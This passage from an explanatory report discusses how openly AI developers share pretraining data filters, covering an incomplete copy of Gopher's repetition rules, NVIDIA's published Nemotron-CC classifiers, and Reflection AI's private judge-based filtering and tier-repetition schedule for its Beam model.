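Their own copy is incomplete too, with only eleven of Gopher's thirteen limits on repetition. The two missing limits concern duplicate paragraphs. Mistakes like these are easy to make, but anyone can easily find and fix them by comparing the two lists line by line. If two groups train the same classifier and get different weights, they can't trace the difference to a single line.

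### Open models with private filters

Recent developers differ widely in what they share. NVIDIA publishes the two relabeled classifiers it made for Nemotron-CC, along with software to run them on large collections. Reflection AI released the weights of its language model, Beam, but much of what went into Beam's filter is private. The 245 billion raw pages came partly from commercial providers, and a proprietary parser turned them into text. The company labeled the examples for the quality classifier with its own judge, a language model with a handwritten prompt. It chose those examples using an older internal quality classifier and internal classifiers for topic and format.

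Even Beam's written rules depended on a private judge. The developers had it score thousands of documents from each domain, then searched for rules with one or two conditions that had a high

efficiency = (average score of kept text − average score of all text) / share of tokens removed

They also read samples of what each promising rule would remove and sometimes adjusted its threshold. Someone given such a rule could apply it exactly, but without the judge's scores couldn't check whether the threshold was a good choice or find the equivalent one for another collection.

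Reflection AI's work also shows that a description can be useful without the original filter. The company adopted Olmo 3's method of repeating the better quality tiers more often, but ranked the pages with its own classifier. It tuned the schedule in new experiments and limited repetition to about two passes, far fewer than Olmo 3 allows. Models trained with this schedule needed roughly 10% less compute than models trained on an even sample of the same tiers.
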